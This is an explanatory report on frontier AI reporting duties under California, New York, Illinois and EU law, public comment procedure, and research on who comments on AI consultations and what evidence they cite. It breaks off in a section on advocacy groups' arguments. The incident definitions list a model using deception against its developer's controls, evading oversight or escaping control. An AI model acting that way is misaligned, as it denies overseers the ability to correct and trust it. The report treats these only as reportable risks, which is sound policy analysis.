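# Civil society participation in public consultations on frontier AI reporting requirements

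## What frontier AI reporting rules require and how the public can comment

A frontier AI reporting requirement is a legal duty on the developer of a leading general-purpose AI model to tell a public authority about the scale of the model's training, its safety test results, the risks the developer sees in it, or the harm it has done. The European Union has had such duties since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. Governments often hold a consultation before they settle the details. A consultation is any formal invitation to comment on a rule, a draft or a policy question, and respondents include AI companies, advocacy groups and private citizens. The authority's obligations to respondents vary widely. A US agency that writes a binding rule must answer serious objections, while a legislative committee can hear testimony without responding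 to it.

### Why governments ask developers to report

Much of the important information about a model's safety is available only to the company that built it. Outsiders can test a released model through its public interface, but they cannot see how it behaved before the developer added safeguards. They also may not know that a model exists while only the company's staff use it.

California's legislators gave their reasons in the opening findings of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces in full. They acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. They wanted prompt incident reports so that officials could respond if a model showed dangerous new capabilities. New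 York's legislators repeated both findings almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, California also started with disclosure to build the evidence for later regulation.

Because the authority still relies on the developer's own account, the state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

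### Four kinds of report

**Training runs.** The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large models. *Article 52*, as published by the Commission, gives a developer two weeks to do so once a model meets the computing threshold or the developer knows it will. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), explains that developers can give notice before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. No US state law has an equivalent. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement, but it covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. A federal rule proposed in September 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, would have covered planned training runs.

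**Safety-test results.** In California, a large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Officials get this information at the same time as the public. The developer may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive passages, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

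**Risk-assessment summaries.** California also requires developers to submit, every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. One such risk is that a model evades the company's oversight before any customer has used it. In California, a developer may set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

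New York requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The definition of an incident is narrower than the phrase suggests. All three state laws list the same events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that results in death or bodily injury;
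- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Of the four listed events, only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. For example, a developer has no duty to tell the state that someone stole a model's weights if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with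 them.

### The duties in the current laws

The table follows the statutory texts. The Illinois entries use the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the Senate passed it in May 2026. The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no later amendment in the House. The EU entries use *Article 55*, which sets out the main duties, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets the fines.

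| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue test |
| Training-run notice | None | None | None | Two weeks, to the Commission |
| Incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
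| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Internal-use risk summaries (large developers) | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | No fixed schedule in the Act |
| Test results | Published summaries (large developers) | Same | Same, and an annual outside audit from 2028 | Developer documents tests; Commission may demand documents |
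| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the three state laws as one template, and most of the table supports this. The main exception is the audit, which Illinois was the first state to require (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the audit's result.

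In all three states, any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, so these laws set no fine for a smaller frontier developer that doesn't report. Press summaries tend to say that the laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers, a trade news site, describes New York's law that way.

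The EU's penalties are much larger, with a ceiling of €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover. Its deadlines are vaguer, because the Act doesn't say how many days developers have to report an incident. Those numbers come from a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies and civil society. The code asks for a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a study of the code by the Dutch non-profit ALLAI. A developer may decline the code and show compliance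 by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU may change its threshold of 10^25 operations, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as under review. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) lets the Commission change the figure by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the parent law. The public can therefore comment on a technical decision that partly determines how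 many companies must report.

The public will see little of what developers file, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Officials will instead publish annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public may also submit incident reports, but officials have to review only those from developers.

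### Notice and comment, step by step

Legislatures wrote the duties in the table. Notice and comment applies instead when a US agency makes a binding rule using power a legislature has given it. BIS followed this process when it opened its 2024 reporting proposal to comment. The steps below apply to federal rulemaking in general under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, not specifically to AI.

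If a proposed rule is significant, a White House office usually reviews it first. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. The 1946 Act sets no minimum length for the comment period that follows. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, and BIS allowed 30 in 2024. Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and people with no stake in the matter, and the agency places the comments in a public file called the docket.

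The agency must then consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, as the Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Courts have generally treated a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would call for a change in the rule. Because the test concerns content, an agency can answer ten thousand copies of one letter with a single paragraph, but it must reply properly to one engineer who finds an error in the cost estimate.

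The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, in which it responds to the comments. It may change the text in response to comments, but the final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that nobody is subject to a requirement they had no chance to comment on. The agency may also withdraw the proposal or leave it pending.

Anyone with standing can then challenge the final rule in court. Judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an unanswered objection is good evidence that it was. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer commenters' concern about how the plan would work if some states dropped out. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so lawyers also write comments with a future lawsuit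 in mind. A win in court usually sends the rule back to the agency, which may issue the same rule again with better reasons, since it owes commenters a reasoned answer but doesn't have to agree with them.

Agencies may skip the notice-and-comment procedure for guidance, for urgent cases with good cause, and for military or foreign affairs functions. The last exception could matter for AI rules with a national security rationale. In January 2025, BIS issued export controls on AI chips and model weights before taking public comments.

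States have their own rules for public comment. In New York, an agency that adopts a rule must publish an assessment of the comments and explain why it rejected significant alternatives. This could soon apply to frontier AI, because the RAISE Act lets the new state office write implementing rules and consider further reporting duties. The office can issue guidance without this process, and the National Law Review reports that it has already used guidance to set the deadline for quarterly summaries at 30 days after the quarter ends. California requires a reply to each objection or recommendation, but SB 53 expressly authorizes the state's emergency office to make regulations only on which federal reporting standards can substitute for the state's. The Illinois act has no general rulemaking clause.

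### Requests for information, EU consultations and hearings

In a request for information, a US agency asks for views without proposing a rule. The White House science office used one in February 2025 to gather ideas for a national AI plan. The agency does not have to reply to comments or produce anything afterwards, and commenters whose arguments are ignored have no final decision to challenge in court. Such requests can still matter because they come while officials are deciding whether to propose a rule.

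The European Commission has a treaty duty to consult widely before it proposes legislation. Its guidelines normally allow 12 weeks for a public consultation and four weeks for feedback on a draft delegated act, such as one to change the computing threshold. They also call for a published summary of the responses. But EU law gives respondents no general right to a reasoned reply, and a court will not ordinarily strike down an EU measure because officials ignored a good comment, as a US court might. A dissatisfied group can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings do not bind the Commission.

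In a legislative hearing, the committee picks the witnesses, and legislators don't have to respond to them. Still, the SB 53 findings cite testimony from legislative hearings among the evidence for the law. Staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that the bill's backers had made changes to address opponents' concerns, including dropping a requirement for independent audits. No procedure required the backers to make these changes. A legislature can also waive its own notice periods. On 25 May 2026, the Illinois House voted 66 to 29 to suspend its rule on advance posting of committee hearings, and a committee approved SB 315 the next day.

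SB 53 also requires a looser kind of consultation when California's Department of Technology makes its annual recommendation on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must take into account "input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list does not name civil society groups, although the word "including" leaves room for them. The act does name such groups elsewhere, reserving seats for labour organisations and public interest advocates on a body that would plan a public computing cluster.

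### Who counts as civil society

A civil society group is a non-profit organisation that represents neither government nor an industry, such as an advocacy group, a research institute or a union. A trade association represents the companies of one industry and comments on their behalf. Many organisations are easy to classify. For example, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, which the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists as the bill's sponsors, are advocacy groups. BSA, which represents business software companies, is a trade association.

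A non-profit is not necessarily a civil society group. Most trade associations are non-profits. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on AI safety, is also a non-profit, but it belongs with the trade associations because its members are developers. The Partnership on AI is harder to classify. Technology companies founded it in 2016, but universities and advocacy groups have since joined, and it does not represent any single industry. A non-profit foundation oversees OpenAI, but OpenAI's comments are plainly those of a developer.

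Classifying organisations by their funders gives yet another result. Brookings lists technology companies among its donors, but its scholars publish under their own names and disagree with one another. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, also takes technology companies' money, and its positions are often close to theirs. A researcher who counts both as industry because of their funders should apply the same test to advocacy groups, which produces odd results. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, received $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, who later founded a frontier developer. Classifying organisations by whom they answer to, through their members and boards, probably works better, but that information is harder to find.

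Official records give researchers limited help in classifying commenters. The US government's comment website asks only whether the sender is an individual, an organisation or anonymous. The Commission's portal offers more categories, including separate ones for non-governmental organisations, business associations and trade unions, but respondents choose their own. Most US counts therefore depend on a researcher's judgement, and the doubtful cases can decide the result. For example, 100 organisations might comment on a rule: 45 companies and trade associations, 30 advocacy groups and unions, and 25 think tanks or company-founded non-profits that are hard to classify. Industry's share of the comments would be 70 per cent if the researcher counted all 25 as industry, and 45 per cent if they were counted as civil society.

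## Who comments on AI rules and what evidence they bring

Researchers have counted and classified the comments in several large AI consultations. These consultations covered AI policy in general, from national strategies to the release of model weights, while the 2024 BIS proposal dealt only with reporting requirements. In most of the consultations, the government did not have to reply to respondents.

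### Comments by type of commenter

The largest consultation was the White House's February 2025 request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Before the government released the comments, Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* put the total at over 8,000. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, gave a final count of 10,068 on its page *Comments Received in Response to*, after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions.

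The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had issued two earlier requests for comment. In April 2023 it asked how to hold AI developers accountable, with questions about audits, assessments and disclosure. Of these consultations, this one probably came closest to covering reporting rules. In its March 2024 report, the agency counted more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations made up 48 per cent of the organisations, non-profit advocacy groups 37 per cent, and academic and research bodies 15 per cent.

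In 2024 NTIA asked for public comment on models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared that request with an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI and a Colombian consultation on a draft AI roadmap. They grouped respondents by how the respondents described themselves. Australia received 510 submissions and published 447.

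*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper, the policy document that preceded the AI Act. The consultation drew 1,216 contributions. The study excluded 460 anonymous contributions, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505 from organisations.

| Consultation | Comments counted | Individuals | Companies and trade associations | Non-profits | Universities and research bodies | Industry share of organisations |
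| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU White Paper, 2020 | 505 | Left out | 201 | 109 | 85 | 40% |
| US, AI accountability, 2023 | About 1,440 | About 1,250 | About 84 | About 65 | About 26 | 48% |
| Australia, 2023 | 447 | 161 | 136 | 65 | 66 | 48% |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 241 | 39 | 17 | 25 | 46% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 42 | 25% |

The rows don't always add up to the total because governments and respondents labelled "other" have no column. Colombia's form was designed for individuals, so its figures mostly show the sector each person worked in.

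The share of comments from individuals ranges from 36 per cent in Australia to about 87 per cent in the 2023 US request. The mix of organisations varies much less, and outside Colombia, industry made up between 40 and 48 per cent of them. Companies and trade associations outnumbered non-profits by roughly two to one in the EU, Australia and the open-weights request, and by a smaller margin in the accountability request.

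These ratios depend on how the researchers classified doubtful cases. Aaronson and Moreno counted think tanks with universities, while Tallberg and colleagues put trade unions under "other". Many of those organisations are civil society groups as defined earlier, so the non-profit counts are too low. If all universities and research bodies were counted with the non-profits, the two sides would be almost equal in the Australian consultation, at 131 to 136, and industry would be slightly behind in the open-weights request.

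Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, discarded 485 of the comments on the Action Plan as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and sorted the rest into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The "Civil Society" group made up 97 per cent of the sorted comments, but it included everyone outside the technology and venture capital industries, such as private individuals, state governments, the US Chamber of Commerce, JPMorgan and PepsiCo. The figures therefore show that technology companies and their investors sent fewer than 3 per cent of the sorted comments, but not how many came from advocacy groups.

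### Counting comments, organisations or pages

Researchers who agree on who belongs in each group can still describe the same docket very differently, depending on whether they count all comments or only those from organisations. In the 2023 accountability request, industry sent about 6 per cent of all comments but 48 per cent of those from organisations. These figures would support both an agency official's claim that the public dominated the docket and an advocacy group's claim that industry was the largest organised interest.

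A minimum length can also remove many individuals' comments from a study. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets at 10 agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of the evidence that commenters cite. They dropped 10,452 comments of less than two pages because earlier research suggested that very short comments seldom contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these, or 61 per cent of the original collection. The true share was probably higher, because the other 2,125 had no information on the type of commenter and averaged only 184 words.

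They then removed another 582 files, including attachments, files without readable text and copies from mass comment campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, and businesses were now the largest group, with 709, or 27 per cent. The filter makes sense for a study of citations, but it makes the final collection a poor guide to who took part.

Counting pages also favours organisations. Comments of two pages or more made up 24 per cent of the original collection. Assuming every shorter comment filled one page, the longer ones would account for most of the pages if they averaged more than 3.2 pages each. Corporate submissions can easily exceed that length. Carvão and colleagues quote from page 12 of Meta's response to the Action Plan request and page 14 of Microsoft's.

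The 2,664 comments came from 1,799 commenters, so a count of comments gives extra weight to organisations that filed more than once. A count of organisations is also distorted, because it counts a trade association once even though it may be commenting on behalf of hundreds of companies, and counts a joint letter once even though dozens of advocacy groups may have signed it.

Copies are also hard to handle. Tran and colleagues treated two comments in a docket as duplicates if their texts were more than 90 per cent similar. They give the example of two letters against special copyright exemptions for AI companies, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business. Apart from a few phrases about the sender's work, the letters were identical. Each sender may have held the view sincerely, but the second letter gave officials almost no new information.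 (Whether mass campaigns affect rules is a separate question, which researchers have studied in other fields.)

Responses to a single request for information may also dominate the collection. The researchers downloaded some comments in bulk from the NITRD site, which hosts the Action Plan responses. If they took all 10,068, those responses made up nearly three-quarters of the comments they started with.

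### How much evidence each group cites

Commenters cite sources in hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, usually in PDF files. Tran and colleagues converted the files to text and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract each citing sentence and its source, with separate instructions for each citation style. To check the results, they marked up 4,813 pieces of citation text in 101 comments by hand and compared them with the model's output.

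The model found 90 per cent of the citing sentences, and 82 per cent of the sentences it returned were correct. The corresponding figures for links were 82 and 80 per cent. These errors would bias the comparison between groups only if they affected some groups more than others. That could happen if, for example, advocacy groups preferred footnotes and companies preferred links, but the model performed about equally well on both.

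The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, mostly by matching web addresses and citation formats. They had a second language model, Claude Opus 5, search the web for the sources that this method couldn't place. They kept only its high-confidence answers and coded the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they kept, and 620 were correct. Websites accounted for 54 per cent of all citations and research articles for 20 per cent.

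The classification of commenters was less successful. An automated tool assigned each organisation an industry code, and in a test on 100 organisations it was right 84 per cent of the time. Only codes with high confidence scores were kept, but some errors probably remain. Random errors of this kind tend to make groups look more alike than they are.

The main result comes from a regression that predicts the number of citations in a comment from the type of commenter. It adjusts for length, since longer comments cite more, and allows for the habits of organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. The table gives the ratios from the regression. The last column multiplies each ratio by 4.01, the predicted number of citations in a business comment of typical length.

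| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval | Predicted citations at typical length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | Reference group | 4.0 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
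| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

The gap in citations between civil society groups and businesses is large and statistically clear. Civil society comments also had 1.39 times as many citations as trade association comments, but the confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.99, so the data are compatible with no difference between those two groups.

Companies and their trade associations seem to divide the work of commenting. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government documents at 2.3 times, but cited research at about the same rate. A company can make its commercial case in its own comment and leave the legal argument to its association. Comparing advocacy groups only with companies therefore understates how well prepared industry is.

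Universities specialised even more, citing research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Civil society groups cited more of every type of source than businesses did, including about 3.4 times as much research and 2.2 times as many legal sources. The legal sources could help groups preserve an objection for court, but the researchers did not examine whether commenters used them that way.

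#### Citing one's own work

Commenters may also cite themselves. Tran and colleagues counted a citation as self-citation if it led to the commenter's own website or to research by people affiliated with the organisation. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56 per cent cited themselves at least once. Just 38 organisations made 54.8 per cent of the self-citations.

Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves most, as food companies did in Lauber and colleagues' analysis of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between the types of commenter. The measure works better for research articles than for websites, so it may miss some self-citation by organisations that mostly publish reports and blog posts.

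When organisations cited their own research, businesses may have been more likely than civil society groups to cite preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations and 49 per cent of civil society groups'. These percentages come from only 117 and 179 self-citations, respectively, and Tran and colleagues present the difference as a lead for further study. Preprints are common in AI research and made up 42 per cent of all research citations in the comments.

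#### What the citation counts can and cannot show

Tran and colleagues used their results to test for information capture, in which a group gains control over a regulator's decision through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. They found little evidence that public comments alone produce it, because businesses cited less than other organisations and did not supply more technical material.

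The regression is a weak test of that idea because it compares comments of equal length, and length is a large part of volume. In the fitted model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as an advocacy group's would therefore contain about as many citations but give an official twice as much text to read.

Much of what a developer knows also has no source to cite. For example, a company might tell an agency, based on internal experience, that a proposed test would take its engineers four months. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and a count of citations wouldn't include it, but it could matter a great deal to a reporting rule.

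The paper's title comes from political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who bring evidence for a favoured policy, and "honest brokers", who widen the choice of policies. Tran and colleagues place civil society groups among the honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. The data are not enough to support that label, because an advocacy group can cite varied sources that all support one position, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured. They also found that 13 of the 38 heaviest self-citers were civil society groups, which counts against the label.

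They did not measure influence either, since many of the dockets had not led to an actual regulation. They included a docket only if the government had responded to it, for instance with guidance or a report, so a proposal that an agency quietly dropped would not qualify. If commenters help stop proposals, the collection would leave out some of their greatest successes.

### What commenters care about

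*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to analyse the responses to the Action Plan request and the finished plan. Individuals expressed strong concern about how AI would affect people's lives, while other commenters wrote more about how AI should develop. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less visible in it.

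Similar topics in the comments and the plan don't show that companies persuaded the government. The administration had set its direction in an executive order in January 2025, before anyone commented. When it requested comments, it asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to avoid burdensome requirements on private companies, according to NITRD. Companies may have already agreed with that direction or written their comments to fit it.

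Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies and 11 from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The companies mostly wanted light regulation, investment in infrastructure and a single national standard instead of separate state laws. Google, for example, asked the government to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Such a law could have blocked the state reporting duties that California and New York later adopted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, by contrast, pointed to state legislatures' work on fairness and legal compliance.

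Companies also disagreed with one another about oversight. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits. Google supported published technical reports on models, as long as developers did not have to reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said developers should have to test their systems for national security risks if there was evidence of critical risks. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures, for example, argued that state impact assessments would hurt startups.

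Advocacy groups asked for measures that companies seldom mentioned. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias and clear records of how systems reach decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted agencies to invite public comment before they buy AI tools. Like frontier reporting laws, these proposals call for disclosure, but they concern discrimination and surveillance by systems already in use, while the laws mostly concern catastrophes that the most capable models might cause.

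#### Catastrophic risk beside jobs, copyright and privacy

Catastrophic risk seems to have been a minority concern in the Action Plan comments. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to give each comment up to two of six labels, including "Safety Advocate" for commenters who put long-term and catastrophic risks first. They describe this group as small, and the submissions they discuss under that label come from two companies, Anthropic and Intel. They found safety advocacy largely absent from the industry's comments, with Anthropic as the main exception.

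Their labels are poorly suited to measuring how often commenters mentioned the subject. A person who wrote mainly about copyright and jobs but added a sentence about human extinction would probably have received other labels. The model also had instructions to use the label "National Security Hawk" for comments that stressed American leadership in global competition. A group that asked for tests of whether models could help build weapons might therefore have received that label, even if its main worry was mass death. The instructions list "containment" as a typical phrase for both labels.

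Jobs, copyright and privacy have no separate labels. The label "Public Interest AI" covers concerns about creators' rights, consent and surveillance, along with accessibility and fairness. The labels therefore can't show whether more people wrote about catastrophe than about, say, copyright.

The clearest evidence on popular concerns comes from 463 comments that fitted only one label. Their main theme, according to Carvão and colleagues, was the use of copyrighted creative work without permission, which many commenters called theft. Commenters also feared job losses, environmental damage and threats to national security, and some wanted a halt to AI development. These comments made up about 5 per cent of the "Civil Society" group and contained no detailed policy proposals, so they may not be typical of the rest.

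A demand to stop AI development may come from fear of catastrophe or from anger about copyright. A count of critical comments will not show whether the public supports incident reports for frontier models. Many critics of AI had no reason to mention reporting because the request did not propose a reporting rule.

The EU's 2020 consultation asked everyone the same questions, which makes groups easier to compare. Respondents rated six concerns about AI from 1 to 5, including safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six answers. They did the same for six questions on the importance of mandatory requirements, such as keeping records, human oversight and clear safety rules. They then used a regression to estimate the average scores for each group:

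| | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and wanted looser rules, but on average they still rated the mandatory requirements above "important". Respondents disagreed about how strict the rules should be, but few wanted no rules at all. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

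The questions are less informative about catastrophic risk because the six concerns did not include mass casualties or loss of control, although "safety" could cover them. Only about a quarter of the businesses were technology companies, so most answers came from firms that might use AI rather than build it. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so we can't learn much from the averages about how strongly the keenest groups felt.

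### Who does not comment, and why

Nobody has a complete list of the people and organisations with an interest in AI rules, so it is hard to say who is missing. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own sample. They also report that scholars disagree about EU consultations in general. Some found that the Commission had reduced bias in participation, while others found that businesses were overrepresented, especially on technical subjects with little public attention. Reporting rules are often subjects of this kind, and a rule on computing thresholds and incident deadlines is unlikely to attract as many responses as a dispute over artists' livelihoods.

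#### Short deadlines and difficult questions

Most of the direct evidence on barriers to participation comes from Aaronson and Moreno. Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and gave people just over a week to comment. It did not attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline. Of the 73 responses, 42 came from academics and only three from civil society organisations.

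NTIA gave the public 36 days to comment on open model weights. Anyone could reply online, by mail or by telephone, but the notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Answering all 61 at two hours each would take one person about three working weeks. A large company can divide that work among lawyers, engineers and policy staff, while a small advocacy group may have one person who covers AI along with several other subjects.

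The agency also did little to find respondents outside its usual circle. It announced the request in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, and Aaronson and Moreno found no sign of partnerships with civil society groups. Only 17 non-profits commented, though several of the 25 think tanks and research bodies that responded may also have been non-profits. Either number is small for a country of more than 330 million people.

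Australia made more effort to gather comments, accepting them for two months and holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which together had 549 participants. Relative to population, it received nearly 20 times as many written submissions as the United States did on open weights. Better outreach may explain part of the difference, but the consultation also coincided with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scandal over an automated system the government used to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. Many Australians therefore had a recent reason to worry about government use of algorithms. Some of the background material was still written for readers familiar with AI governance, and not all respondents answered every question.

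A consultation with a short deadline can still draw many responses. The Action Plan request was open for 37 days, about as long as the open-weights request, and drew about 30 times as many responses. The same federal office later received only 333 responses to a request about its AI research strategy, according to NITRD, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the office said it would also consider the earlier Action Plan comments. Public interest in the subject seems to matter at least as much as the time allowed. A person who is angry about copyright can write a page in an evening, but a group needs longer to gather evidence, consult its members and obtain legal advice. A short deadline therefore probably reduces the detail of civil society comments more than the number of responses.

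#### Staff time and money

The evidence on resources is thinner. Carvão and colleagues mention limited funding and the dominance of commercial interests as problems for public-interest groups, but they did not measure either. Civil society groups cite more than twice as much as businesses at equal length, but this does not show that they have plenty of capacity, because the data cover only groups that submitted a comment of two pages or more and exclude those with no staff to write one. To measure the effect of money and staff, researchers would have to survey groups that considered commenting and decided against it.

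Location may also help the better-funded organisations. Tallberg and colleagues found a large number of respondents in Belgium, where many groups keep offices to lobby the EU. Their results held when they excluded these respondents, but a group without a Brussels office may still find it harder to follow a consultation and respond in time.

#### Doubts about whether comments matter

Some people may stay silent because they expect officials to ignore them. On average, only 32 per cent of people in OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite.

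Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments they studied was truly responsive to comments. Colombia said that comments had improved its roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. In the United States, NTIA acknowledged the comments in its report on open weights without explaining how they had affected it. Australia published a response that linked specific concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The conclusion seems harsh on Australia, since respondents there could at least see what the government had done with some of their suggestions.

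## How advocacy groups argue that reporting protects against catastrophic risk

Few commenters on the AI Action Plan seem to have prioritised catastrophic risk, but several groups that specialise in it responded to BIS's 2024 reporting proposal. The proposal would have required developers of the largest models to report quarterly on their training plans, safety tests and security measures. The groups' comments show why advocates think reporting to the government could help prevent a disaster.

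No group sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their comments, it runs like this:

1. A model may become dangerous before its developer releases it.
2. At that stage, only the developer can see the danger.
3. The developer has reasons not to tell anyone.
4. A compulsory report would reach a public authority in time.
5. The authority could then do something about the danger.

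The argument works only if every step is true. For example, a legal duty to report adds little if developers would have warned the government anyway. The groups offered better evidence that a company might find a danger and not report it than that an agency could do much with the information.

### National security and public safety

The groups gave different reasons for wanting the reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) refers to the national defence more than a dozen times and to the rights and safety of the public once. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, warned of "catastrophic national security risks" in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), but it also hoped the reports would show whether the industry was meeting the military's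 needs.

Encode Justice was a youth movement that later shortened its name to Encode and sponsored SB 53. Its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for "a clear window" into AI companies, partly so that the armed forces could adopt their models with confidence. The comment treated slow military adoption as a danger in its own right. It also mentioned public safety, but never used the word "catastrophic".

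In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made recommendations mostly about who should send reports and who should receive them.

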